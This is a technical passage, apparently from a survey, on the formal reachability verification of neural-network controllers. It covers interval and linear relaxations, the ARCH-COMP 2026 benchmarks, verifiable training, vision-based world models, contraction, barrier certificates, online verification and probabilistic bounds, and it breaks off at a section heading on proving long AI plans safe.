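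The remaining excess arises because the program bounds each ReLU separately. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes this as a barrier that limits the precision of every method that does so. Multi-neuron methods enclose several ReLUs jointly, and in the example they can recover the exact maximum of 2. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), a method that treats k neurons jointly is as precise as any layer-by-layer relaxation can be if no layer has more than k neurons.

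Linear bounds on a ReLU are only first-order accurate near its kink at zero. If the input v lies between −w and w, the upper bound is w/2 too high at v = 0, so halving the range only halves the gap. A program can remove this error by treating v ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0 as separate cases, because the ReLU is linear in each, but N neurons whose inputs could have either sign can produce 2^N cases.

### Depth as a second horizon

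For interval bounds, a layer has the same effect as a time step. A ReLU never widens an interval, so after L layers the widths are at most

|W_L|·…·|W₂|·|W₁|·w(0)

and they reach this limit if every ReLU's input stays positive. Ten layers that each rotate two numbers by 45 degrees, with biases large enough to keep all the inputs positive, therefore widen the intervals 32-fold, just as ten re-enclosures widen Moore's rotating square.

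The number of neurons in a layer has the same effect as the dimension. With 64 neurons, a random orthogonal matrix widens boxes by a factor of about 6.4, so three such layers can widen them about 260-fold.

In a closed loop, the whole network runs each time the controller acts. A controller with five hidden layers that acts 50 times therefore puts 250 hidden layers between the starting state and the final one, in addition to the dynamics between actions.

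### Losing the link between state and action

A program can bound a controller perfectly and still lose control of the loop. Consider a system with one variable,

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

where the controller is a small network that computes u = −x/2:

u = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x)

The true state halves at every step. If x lies between −w and w, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the action, −w/2 to w/2. But adding this interval to the interval for x allows the highest state to occur with the strongest upward action, although the controller always pushes a high state down. This is the dependency problem again, and it makes the computed set grow by half at every step.

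Linear bounds preserve part of the link between state and action. With α = 1, the action is at most −¾x + ¼w, so the next state is at most ¼x + ¼w, which never exceeds w/2. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the choice of slope when the initial states range from −1 to 1.

| How the program bounds the action | Width factor per step | Furthest state after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 1.5 | 57.7 |
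| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, α = ½ | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| True system | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Current tools preserve this link in different ways. CROWN-Reach inserts linear bounds on the controller into Taylor models of the dynamics. CORA carries polynomial zonotopes through the network, so the action and the state can share the same labelled factors. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analyse the controller and the dynamics over several time steps as one large computation, splitting the problem where the bounds are loose. They still call scalability the central obstacle. Solvers that split do not scale to large networks, and solvers that only pass bounds forward lose too much precision.

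### What interval bounds can never prove

Networks can be trained to make their outputs easier to bound. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that this cannot fully succeed with intervals, even for a problem with three points on a line.

The points −2 and 2 have the label −1, and the point 0 has the label +1. A network assigns a label through the sign of its output, and it is completely robust if it gives the right sign for every input less than 1 away from each point. The network

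f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

equals 1 − |x| and is completely robust. But for x between −r and r, interval arithmetic gives an output between 1 − 2r and 1, which proves the label only for r below ½. (Linear bounds prove it for every r below 1.)

No other ReLU network, of any size or shape, closes this gap completely. A completely robust network has negative output just outside the interval from −1 to 1 and positive output inside it, so by continuity its output is 0 at both ends. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network has the same output at both ends of an interval, then the bounds that interval analysis computes for some strictly smaller interval also include that output. The bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore contain 0, so interval analysis cannot prove the label there.

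The theorem does not rule out a network that interval analysis can verify up to a radius of 0.99. An earlier result that Mirman and colleagues cite shows that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate functions in general. The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. For any number of points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, some network of this kind is completely robust. But interval analysis cannot prove any network with one hidden layer robust to radius α if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up, which is 25 points for α = 0.1.

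In 2021 the best methods could certify about 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% correctly.

### The 2026 competition

Each year the ARCH-COMP competition tests tools on systems with neural-network controllers. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax) attempted 12 benchmarks. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the dynamics, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. The table divides some benchmarks by controller or task. The steps are control actions, and a dash means the competition report gives no network size.

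| Benchmark | Variables | Steps | Hidden layers × neurons | Verified by | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 × 20 | all four | |
| TORA (cart with rotating weight), stay in a box | 4 | 20 | 3 layers | all but immrax | |
| TORA, reach a target | 4 | 10 | 3 × 20 | all four | |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 1 × 500 | all but immrax | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 | 10 | nine networks of 5 × 20 | all but immrax, for some starting climb rates | violations for the others |
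| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | – | all but immrax | violation in immrax's version |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | – | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | CORA undecided |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 4 | 20 | – | none | violation found |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | – | none | violation found |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 × 64 | all but immrax | immrax unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 3 × 64 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach too loose |
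| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 2 × 256 | none | CORA's set explodes, JuliaReach too loose |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach failed |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2 × 64 | all four | |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 4 | 500 | – | CORA, from a smaller starting set | CROWN-Reach undecided |

immrax entered only six of these tasks, and it assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analyses slightly different systems. For attitude control, its results table records a violation while the text describes a successful proof.

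The competition report lists no timeouts. When a tool failed on a system that appeared safe in simulation, its bounds had usually become too loose. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after the starting range of each of six variables was reduced to a hundredth of its size, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. CROWN-Reach verified the full starting set in 58 minutes by splitting it into 1,024 pieces, while CORA took 33 seconds.

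CartPole has by far the longest horizon, with 500 actions in ten seconds. CORA verified it with each variable's starting range shrunk to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the enclosures more conservative. In the docking problem, the equations are linear and simulations look stable, but CORA's enclosure still explodes. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this benchmark's difficulty to its nonlinear safety condition.

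The set of solved and unsolved problems was essentially the same as in 2025. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers.

### Training a system to be verifiable

The two navigation controllers were included to test whether training can make verification easier. One learned through standard reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The other, the robust controller, learned from whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller but 2.3 seconds for the robust one.

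Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, put the verifier inside the training process. They also represent the dynamics by a ReLU network, so K steps of the loop form one deep network. Since its bounds loosen as K grows, training starts with one step and lengthens the horizon gradually:

1. At stage k, the program divides the starting set into regions and encloses the states reachable from each after k steps.
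2. It trains the controller on a loss that combines the usual reward and safety terms with a penalty for any enclosure that overlaps an unsafe region.
3. It stores regions that came close to danger and keeps training on them, so that later stages do not undo earlier ones.
4. After the last stage, it groups the starting regions that still fail and trains a separate controller for each group.

The program saves memory by computing long horizons in segments and passing a box from one segment to the next. Passing boxes would normally cause wrapping, but training rewards controllers that keep the boxes small. Working in segments cut the time for 20 training rounds on a 20-step lane-following problem from 186 to 25 seconds.

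The comparison methods in the next table train for safety but not for verifiability.

| Task | Variables | Steps verified | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles with a car | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in space | 12 | 15 | 4 |

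Many of the comparison controllers were nearly as safe in tests. In the plane with fixed obstacles, one stayed safe for 500 steps from over 99.9% of sampled starting states, but the verifier could prove safety for only 14 steps. The new controllers had no failures in 10 million samples over 500 steps. Training therefore mainly increased the number of steps for which safety could be proved. It reduced reward only slightly except in lane following, where the average fell from as much as 383 to 214.

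The horizons are short in real time. The quadrotor models advance 0.02 seconds per step, so 50 steps cover one second and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. The dynamics networks have only two layers of 6 to 16 ReLUs and include no disturbances. The proofs apply to these networks, not to the vehicles they approximate.

The competition's quadrotor proofs cover 50 control steps, or five seconds, with 12 variables and ordinary physical equations. They cover a longer horizon than Wu and colleagues did at the same dimension, although the task has no obstacles. Other researchers have also added reachability to training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) reports policies for a unicycle and a six-variable quadrotor that are quick to train and verify, which matters if the safety requirements change during operation.

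*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* trains both the dynamics and the controller to have tight bounds, which slightly reduces performance. The enclosures were still loose over longer horizons. In continuous-time runs of a quadrotor at five times the usual horizon, the median enclosure had 18.6 times the volume found by dense sampling, and splitting reduced this to 6.2 times. These medians exclude runs in which the enclosure became infinite.

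### Replacing the camera

Many controllers act on camera images, and no equation gives the image a camera will record in each state. Researchers therefore train a network to generate the image from the state, and they replace the camera with this network. The loop then has only a few state variables, but every step still passes through an image with hundreds or thousands of pixels.

In 2022 Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for an aircraft taxiing on a runway, using a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces varied images from random numbers. In 2025 Feiyang Cai and colleagues used a GAN for a car that brakes for an obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could not determine whether 38% of them were safe.

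Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolved every cell of the braking problem with Cai's GAN. The system has two state variables and a horizon of 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision or other failure from at least one state in each of the remaining 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, including about 1,030 hours on the previously unresolved cells, or roughly 16 minutes for each of those cells. With 12 variables, a grid with the same 100 divisions per axis would have 10²⁴ cells.

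Forward enclosures alone proved only 2,208 cells safe. Another 3,774 needed a backward analysis, in which the program stops the forward computation at an intermediate step and shows that no state in the enclosure can still reach the unsafe region. The program therefore doesn't have to propagate one growing set over the whole horizon.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a smaller network whose extra inputs represent physical conditions, such as lighting. A proof then covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of random numbers with no clear meaning. The researchers settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours and had not yet analysed most of the others.

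How much can be verified also depends on the network that reads the images. Within ten hours, the program verified 120 cells with a simple convolutional network but only 10 with a larger one based on attention, the mechanism used in language models. The larger network was much harder to verify, but it estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the random inputs, so each state produces exactly one image. On four benchmarks with a horizon of 20 steps, this made the reachable sets 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN. They also compared four ways to bound the combined image generator and controller. The table lists the widths of the computed bounds on the safety margin.

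| Method | CartPole: width | CartPole: seconds | Braking: width | Braking: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.695 | 0.07 | 1.960 | 0.13 |
| Fast linear bounds (LiRPA) | 0.013 | 0.81 | 0.624 | 1.85 |
| Tighter linear bounds (CROWN) | 0.010 | 53 | 0.231 | 98 |
| Star sets (StarV) | 0.010 | 894 | 0.205 | 149 |

Interval bounds were too loose to be useful, even with splitting. On the full CartPole problem, more than 130,000 interval computations certified no part of the starting set. Fast linear bounds, with cuts along the variables that most affected the controller's actions, left 8% of the set undecided. On the braking problem with four uncertain quantities, 56% remained undecided.

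Geng and colleagues also measured where the excess came from. On average, the image generator and controller caused 67% to 78% of it, and the dynamics caused the rest. The networks' share was 36% to 62% for starting boxes 1% as wide as the full range, and 83% to 96% for boxes 10% as wide, because the images vary more across a wider box and the bounds on the ReLUs become looser.

Geng and colleagues regard random inputs to the image generator as harmful because they make the verifier consider images that the camera would never produce. Akinwande and colleagues object that a generator with one image per state leaves out the variation in lighting and weather that makes the problem hard. Each proof applies only to images its generator can produce, so it does not cover a dirty lens or an unexpected object that the generator cannot draw. In the braking problem, Geng and colleagues' simulated trajectories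 differed from those with the real camera frames by about 4.5% of the range of each variable, and neither group has a guaranteed bound on the difference.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses a GAN in place of the camera and trains controllers to stay safe for as many steps as possible. It relies on a finite sample of starting states, so the result holds with high probability over the starting states rather than for all of them.

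### Learned world models

A more general approach is to learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Many such models compress each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and make their predictions in terms of that list. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that future agents should learn models that formal methods can analyse, but presents this as a research goal.

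High dimension is an obstacle. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a world model with 544 latent variables to identify states from which failure is unavoidable. Computing these states exactly is intractable at that size, so the method learns an approximation and gives no proof. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans robot movements with reachable sets in a more compact latent space and obtains probabilistic guarantees.

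Even a perfect enclosure of a world model's predictions would not prove a plan safe, because the model itself has errors. If each one-step prediction is wrong by at most δ and the dynamics magnify differences by a factor of at most λ per step, the bound on the gap between predicted and real states follows the same recursion as over-approximation error, so it grows exponentially with the horizon when λ is above 1. The program would have to enlarge its enclosure by this bound before the proof applied to the real system. It would also need a δ that holds for every state in the enlarged set, which the average error on test data does not provide.

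The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes conditions under which a safety certificate learned in latent space remains valid for the original system. These conditions require the latent dynamics to match the true dynamics closely enough, so proving safety this way still requires a bound on the mismatch.

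## Ways to avoid a long horizon: contraction, invariant sets, online checks and probabilistic bounds

When a program carries one enclosure through every step, an early error can grow over the rest of the horizon. Contraction analysis, invariant sets, online verification and probabilistic bounds avoid or limit this growth, but each requires a condition that many systems do not meet.

### Contraction

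A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially fast. To test for this, let J(x) be the matrix of partial derivatives of f in the equation x′ = f(x). Over a short time h, the dynamics multiply the difference between two nearby trajectories by approximately I + h·J(x), where I is the identity matrix. The matrix measure of J is

μ(J) = limit of (‖I + h·J‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to 0

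where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. It is the fastest rate at which the distance between the trajectories can grow. Suppose μ(J(x)) is at most −c, for some positive c, throughout a convex region that the trajectories never leave. Then their distance after time t is at most e^(−ct) times their initial distance.

The result depends on how we measure distance. For the pendulum with friction, x′ = y and y′ = −x − y, the true set shrinks at a rate of 0.5, but plain boxes grow at a rate of 0.62.

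| Distance of (x, y) from the origin | Matrix measure |
|---|---|
| \|x\| + \|y\| | 1 |
| √(x² + y²) | 0 |
| √(x² + xy + y²) | −0.5 |

For the distance in the top row, *Switching control for incremental stabilization of nonlinear systems via contraction theory* (2015) gives the matrix measure as the largest column total, where each total adds the diagonal entry, with its sign, to the absolute values of the other entries. For the ordinary distance in the middle row, the matrix measure is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, as *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) states. For the bottom row, the derivative of x² + xy + y² along a trajectory is −(x² + xy + y²), so √(x² + xy + y²) shrinks at a rate of exactly 0.5.

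Suppose the program adds an error of at most 0.01, measured in this last distance, at every step of 0.1 time units. Each step also multiplies the error from earlier steps by at most e^(−0.05), or about 0.951. By the recursion for error growth, the total error never exceeds about 0.21, however long the horizon.

Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, turn this into an algorithm. It simulates one trajectory from the centre of a ball of starting states and bounds how far any other trajectory starting in the ball can be from it. They note that a Lipschitz constant would give a worse bound, because it is never negative and so the bound could not shrink over time. They apply the method to models of protein production with up to 200 variables, which contract for any values of their parameters.

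The algorithm also works when distances grow in some places and shrink in others. For an electronic oscillator with two variables, it took 158 seconds and gave somewhat loose sets. Choosing a new distance measure at each step gave tighter sets but took 7,979 seconds. Without contraction, an accurate result can require splitting the starting set into many small balls.

Contraction also excludes many kinds of behaviour. A contracting system whose equations do not change over time settles at the same equilibrium from every starting state, as *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) notes. A system with two stable equilibria therefore cannot be contracting as a whole, and neither can a chaotic one.

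### Creating contraction with feedback

Feedback control can make a system contracting. Let x and y be the deviations of a cart on a level, frictionless track from its planned position and speed. With no correction, x′ = y and y′ = 0, so a speed error of 0.1 metres per second causes a position error of 10 metres after 100 seconds. If the controller adds a correcting acceleration of −x − y, the equations become those of the pendulum with friction, and deviations shrink at a rate of 0.5. The plan can still take the cart anywhere. Feedback reduces the true spread of the system as well as the over-approximation error.

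If disturbances keep pushing the system off its plan, a contracting controller holds it inside a tube around the plan. *Neural Robust Control on Lie Groups Using Contraction Methods (Extended Version)* (2026) derives a bound of the form

E′ ≤ −2c·E + b·w²

where E is the squared deviation, w bounds the disturbance and b is a constant. Whatever its initial value, E therefore falls towards b·w²/(2c) or below.

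Feedback cannot make every system contract. According to *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025), the directions that the controller cannot act on must contract by themselves. In the cart example, acceleration has no immediate effect on the distance √(x² + xy + y²) when y = −x/2. But the cart is already moving back towards the plan, so the distance shrinks at a rate of 0.5 without the controller.

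In *VISION-SLS* (2026), a model of a humanoid robot with 59 state variables and 23 inputs tracks a planned backflip. Under disturbances, runs without feedback left the computed tubes, while all runs with feedback stayed inside.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a neural controller together with a second network that defines the distance used to measure contraction. For a quadrotor with 10 state variables, they proved contraction throughout a region with speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. Training took under 11 minutes.

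The proof encloses a matrix in intervals, so the dependency problem returns. In a one-variable example, the standard contraction condition requires an expression to be at most 0, but interval evaluation puts it between −5.75 and 1.5. Rearranging the expression gives −5 to 0, which is enough for a proof. The program then has to check 2ⁿ matrices for each interval matrix with n variables, which is 1,024 for the quadrotor but about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

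Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that the quadrotor stays inside the region, and in simulation some trajectories left it and came back. The contraction guarantee holds only if the planned path has a wide enough margin inside the region, so a long-run safety proof also needs a set that the system cannot leave.

### Invariant sets and barrier certificates

An invariant set is a set that the system cannot leave once inside it. To prove safety over an unlimited horizon, it is enough to find a set S that meets three conditions:

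1. S contains every allowed starting state.
2. S contains no unsafe state.
3. From every state in S, one step leads to another state in S, whatever the disturbance.

If the state starts in a set S, and every state in S leads to another state in S under every allowed disturbance, then by induction the state is in S at every step. For example, suppose x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + d(k), where the disturbance d(k) lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If x is between −1 and 1, the next value has magnitude at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. This one-step calculation proves that x stays between −1 and 1 forever if it starts there.

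A barrier certificate describes such a set with a function B. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for differential equations in which B must be positive at every unsafe state and zero or negative at every starting state. Wherever B = 0, it must be decreasing along the trajectory, so no trajectory can cross from negative to positive values of B.

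For the cart with feedback, let

B = x² + xy + y² − 1

Suppose both deviations start between −0.5 and 0.5. Then B is initially at most −0.25. If a position error of 1.2 metres or more is unsafe, B is at least 0.08 at every unsafe state. On the boundary, where x² + xy + y² = 1, B falls at a rate of 1. All three conditions hold, so the cart is safe for all time.

The invariant set can be much larger than the reachable set. In this example it includes position errors of up to 1.15 metres, but the cart never gets more than 0.64 metres from its plan.

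In *Comparison of Reachability Methods for Uncertain Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2013), Ben Makhlouf, Hänsch and Kowalewski measured this loss on a nine-variable model of three automated vehicles behind a human-driven leader. For the first gap, a step-by-step zonotope computation over 20 seconds gave a minimum safe distance of 23 metres. An invariant ellipsoid gave 26 metres, and an invariant set built from separate subsystems gave 43. The ellipsoid also required an extensive search for one parameter, and a poor choice raised the distance to 94 metres.

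Looking several steps ahead can make a proof easier. Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 20%. The square with x and y between −1 and 1 is not invariant, because one step moves a corner onto an axis at a distance of 1.13 from the origin. But two steps turn the state by 90 degrees and shrink it by 36%, which keeps any state that starts in the square inside it. So if two successive states lie in the square, the next one must too. This kind of certificate is called K-inductive, with K = 2 here. The program must also check that the first K states are safe.

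### Finding a certificate in many dimensions

Every safe discrete-time system has a certificate, as *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states. For example, B could be 0 on every reachable state and 1 everywhere else. But constructing that B requires knowing the reachable set, so in practice a program searches a limited family of functions. The difficulty then lies in this search rather than in the number of steps. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) stresses.

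The classical search uses polynomials. Checking whether a polynomial of degree 4 is never negative is NP-hard in general, so programs look for a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. This condition is stricter than necessary, but a standard kind of convex optimisation can check it. Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, explains that the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of a square matrix. For a polynomial of degree 2d, the matrix has one row for each coefficient of a complete polynomial of degree d, so it grows with the number of variables in the same way as a Taylor model. For degree 4, the matrix has 91 rows with 12 variables and more than half a million with 1,000.

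Jaffar's largest example is a quadrotor with 12 state variables. A variant called SDSOS, which needs less computation but is less accurate, handled a humanoid robot with 30 state variables and 14 inputs, for which the full method ran out of memory (*DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017)). Both systems are too large for a grid to be practical, but they are still small.

Neural networks can represent more varied functions than low-degree polynomials. Kranzlmüller and colleagues enclose the network's outputs during training, so that a training loss of zero proves all three conditions. Their method succeeded in every run on 13 benchmarks with two to nine variables. It took about one second on a linear system with eight variables, compared with 68 seconds for a sum-of-squares tool. They found that the required network size depends more on the complexity of the dynamics than on the number of variables.

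*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) presents a method that can prove whether or not a proposed network is a valid certificate. For a system with two variables, an earlier method verified only five of seven certificates and left the other two undecided.

Alavi and colleagues handled a system with 13,659 variables by restricting the problem to monotone systems, in which raising a state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The braking car has this property for position and speed if we count stronger braking as a lower input. Raising any variable of an unsafe state must also leave it unsafe, as with a limit on traffic density. The highest corner of each cell then bounds everything else in the cell, so the program needs to check only the corners. The largest test, a network of oscillators based on a power grid, took 787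 seconds and 13,666 simulator queries. Two methods that did not use monotonicity did not finish within 12 hours on a simpler system with three variables.

The number of queries grows in proportion to n if the number of cells does not depend on n. In a fine grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with n, so the number of queries does too. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. For a linear step with matrix A, however, the usual embedding tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and the step multiplies the gaps between them by |A|, which brings back the wrapping effect.

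### Proving one short manoeuvre at a time

A planner can also build a long proof from short ones. Jaffar computes funnels, which are time-varying sets around a planned path that the system cannot leave before the path ends. Each funnel contains a fixed set of states at its start and ends inside a smaller set, which lies within the next funnel's starting set. A planner can therefore join funnels wherever the planned paths meet, and the set does not grow from one funnel to the next. The feedback must be strong enough to bring the set back to its original size by the end of each funnel. Jaffar's proofs apply to polynomial approximations of the dynamics. Tests with the true equations at 39,000 samples on each funnel's boundary found no violation, but they do not prove that none exists.

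Online verification postpones each proof until the system is running. Matthias Althoff and colleagues developed it for automated vehicles, because nobody can analyse every traffic situation in advance. The program repeats a short cycle:

1. It measures the present state and encloses the possible positions of other road users.
2. It proposes a short manoeuvre followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.
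3. It computes enclosures for the whole sequence and checks that the vehicle cannot collide.
4. If the proof succeeds in time, the vehicle carries out the short manoeuvre. Otherwise it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which the program has already proved safe.

Suppose the earlier car drives at no more than 10.5 metres per second and repeats this cycle every half second. It travels at most 5.25 metres per cycle and then needs at most 13.78 metres to stop, so it can drive for another half second if its sensors show that the next 20 metres are clear and will stay clear. Each proof covers about 3.1 seconds, even if the journey lasts hours. Because every cycle starts from a new measurement, over-approximation error from earlier cycles does not accumulate.

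In 2014 Althoff and John Dolan reported test drives of an automated vehicle using this approach at Carnegie Mellon University. A small number of drives can show that the method works on a real vehicle, but cannot establish an accident rate.

The method depends above all on always having a safe state within reach. The program must verify a first fail-safe manoeuvre before the vehicle moves, and every later plan must end in an invariant set, where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. A car can usually stop, though not safely on a railway crossing. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a holding pattern or a runway within range.

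A larger backup set, meaning the set of safe final states, gives the planner more freedom. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges these sets for systems with limited inputs and leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

The proof also has to finish within the cycle. Wetzlinger and colleagues' proof that a car would avoid six other vehicles took 64 seconds to compute, so it would have to run 128 times faster for a half-second cycle. A loose enclosure makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, but does not make it unsafe. The guarantee fails if a sensor misses an obstacle or another driver does something the model excludes.

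### Why errors in probability only add up

The remaining approach is to allow a small probability of failure. Suppose a model gives a probability distribution for the next state. The total variation distance between this distribution and the true one is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If this distance is at most ε at every state, the model's probability for any event over k steps is within kε of the true probability, whatever the dimension.

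The proof uses a coupling, which draws from two distributions together so that the results agree as often as possible. For example, one coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51. Both can be simulated with a single random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, where each coin lands heads if the number is below its probability. Each coin keeps its original probability of heads, and the two differ only when the number falls between 0.50 and 0.51, which has probability 0.01. Any two distributions can be coupled so that the results differ with probability equal to their total variation distance.

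Now run the model and the real system side by side from the same state:

1. While their states agree, draw both next states from a coupling. They separate with a probability of at most ε.
2. Once they have separated, let each continue on its own.

They are still together after k steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^k. They have therefore separated with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k ≤ kε

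An event such as a collision can happen in one run and not the other only if the runs have separated. So if the model enters an unsafe state within k steps with probability p, the real system does so with probability at most p + kε.

The bound contains neither n nor λ, the factor by which distances grow, because it already assumes the worst once the two runs separate. The table gives the bounds for ε = 0.01.

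| Steps k | 1 − (1 − ε)^k | kε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 5 |

At k = 1/ε (100 steps here), kε reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous. The sharper bound, 1 − (1 − ε)^k, stays below 1 but is hardly more useful by then. No general argument can improve on it, because it is the exact probability of a breakdown within k steps when the real system breaks down with probability ε at each step and the model never does. Keeping kε below 1% for a million steps requires ε below 10⁻⁸.

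### Why ε is hard to establish

Dimension still matters because ε can grow with it. Suppose each of n variables has independent, normally distributed noise, and the model's prediction of each variable's mean is off by 1% of the noise's standard deviation. Each added variable makes the true and predicted distributions slightly easier to distinguish, so the total variation distance between them grows roughly as √n until it approaches 1.

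| Variables n | ε | 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 251 steps |
| 100 | 0.040 | 25 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.383 | 2.6 steps |

If the system has no noise, even a tiny prediction error makes ε equal to 1, because the model and the system never produce exactly the same state.

Estimating ε from data also takes many samples. Learning an arbitrary distribution over m outcomes to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² samples. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million joint outcomes, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of 10¹⁰ samples for a single starting state. Known structure, such as independence between variables, can greatly reduce this. But the bound on ε must hold at every state the plan may visit, including states that are rare in the data.

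### Sampled reachable sets and conformal prediction

Sampling avoids the need for ε if one can observe complete runs of the real system. Conformal prediction turns such runs into a set that contains the next run with a chosen probability:

1. Record N runs and give each a score, such as its greatest distance from the plan at any step.
2. Choose an allowed failure probability α and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
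3. Take the score in position (N + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up, as the radius of a tube around the plan.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the radius is the 95th smallest score. If the next run comes from the same process as these 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the run stays inside the tube with a probability of at least 95%. Since each score covers a whole run, the guarantee does not weaken with the horizon or the dimension, although the tube may become too wide to be useful.

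This argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The assumption fails if the environment changes, if the controller changes, or if someone chooses the plan because it did well on the recorded runs. The 95% is also an average over possible sets of recorded runs, so an unlucky set can give a tube that is too narrow.

If the runs come from a simulator instead, the real system may follow a different distribution. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) notes that a difference of δ in total variation weakens any probability statement by at most δ. By the coupling argument, a simulator with a one-step error of ε gives δ ≤ kε over k steps, so the guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − kε. The guarantee then has the same limit of 1/ε steps.

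Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million requires about 3 million independent runs without a failure. Even then, an unsafe trajectory may exist, as in the systems where nearly 100 million random runs missed a violation. The probability bound can be correct and still give no protection against an opponent who searches for that trajectory.

Zanotta and colleagues use sampling to search for the worst case directly. To show that a system returns to equilibrium from every state in a region, they need a measure of its distance from equilibrium to decrease everywhere in that region. Their program runs many noisy searches for the state where the measure decreases least, or even increases. It uses the highest change found in each batch of searches to estimate an upper limit on the change across the region, and accepts the region if a confidence bound on that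 limit is negative.

They applied this to a system with 500 densely connected variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. They say deterministic methods typically fail beyond 20 variables. But the confidence level assumes the searches have explored the region well enough to reach a stable distribution, which generally can't be confirmed in a finite number of steps. It also assumes the worst case is an isolated peak and not a plateau.

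## What the record implies for proving long AI plans safe

Some researchers want advanced AI systems to act only after a program has proved their actions safe. Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the environment, and for a long plan it must also account for error that grows over many steps.

### What the proposals ask for

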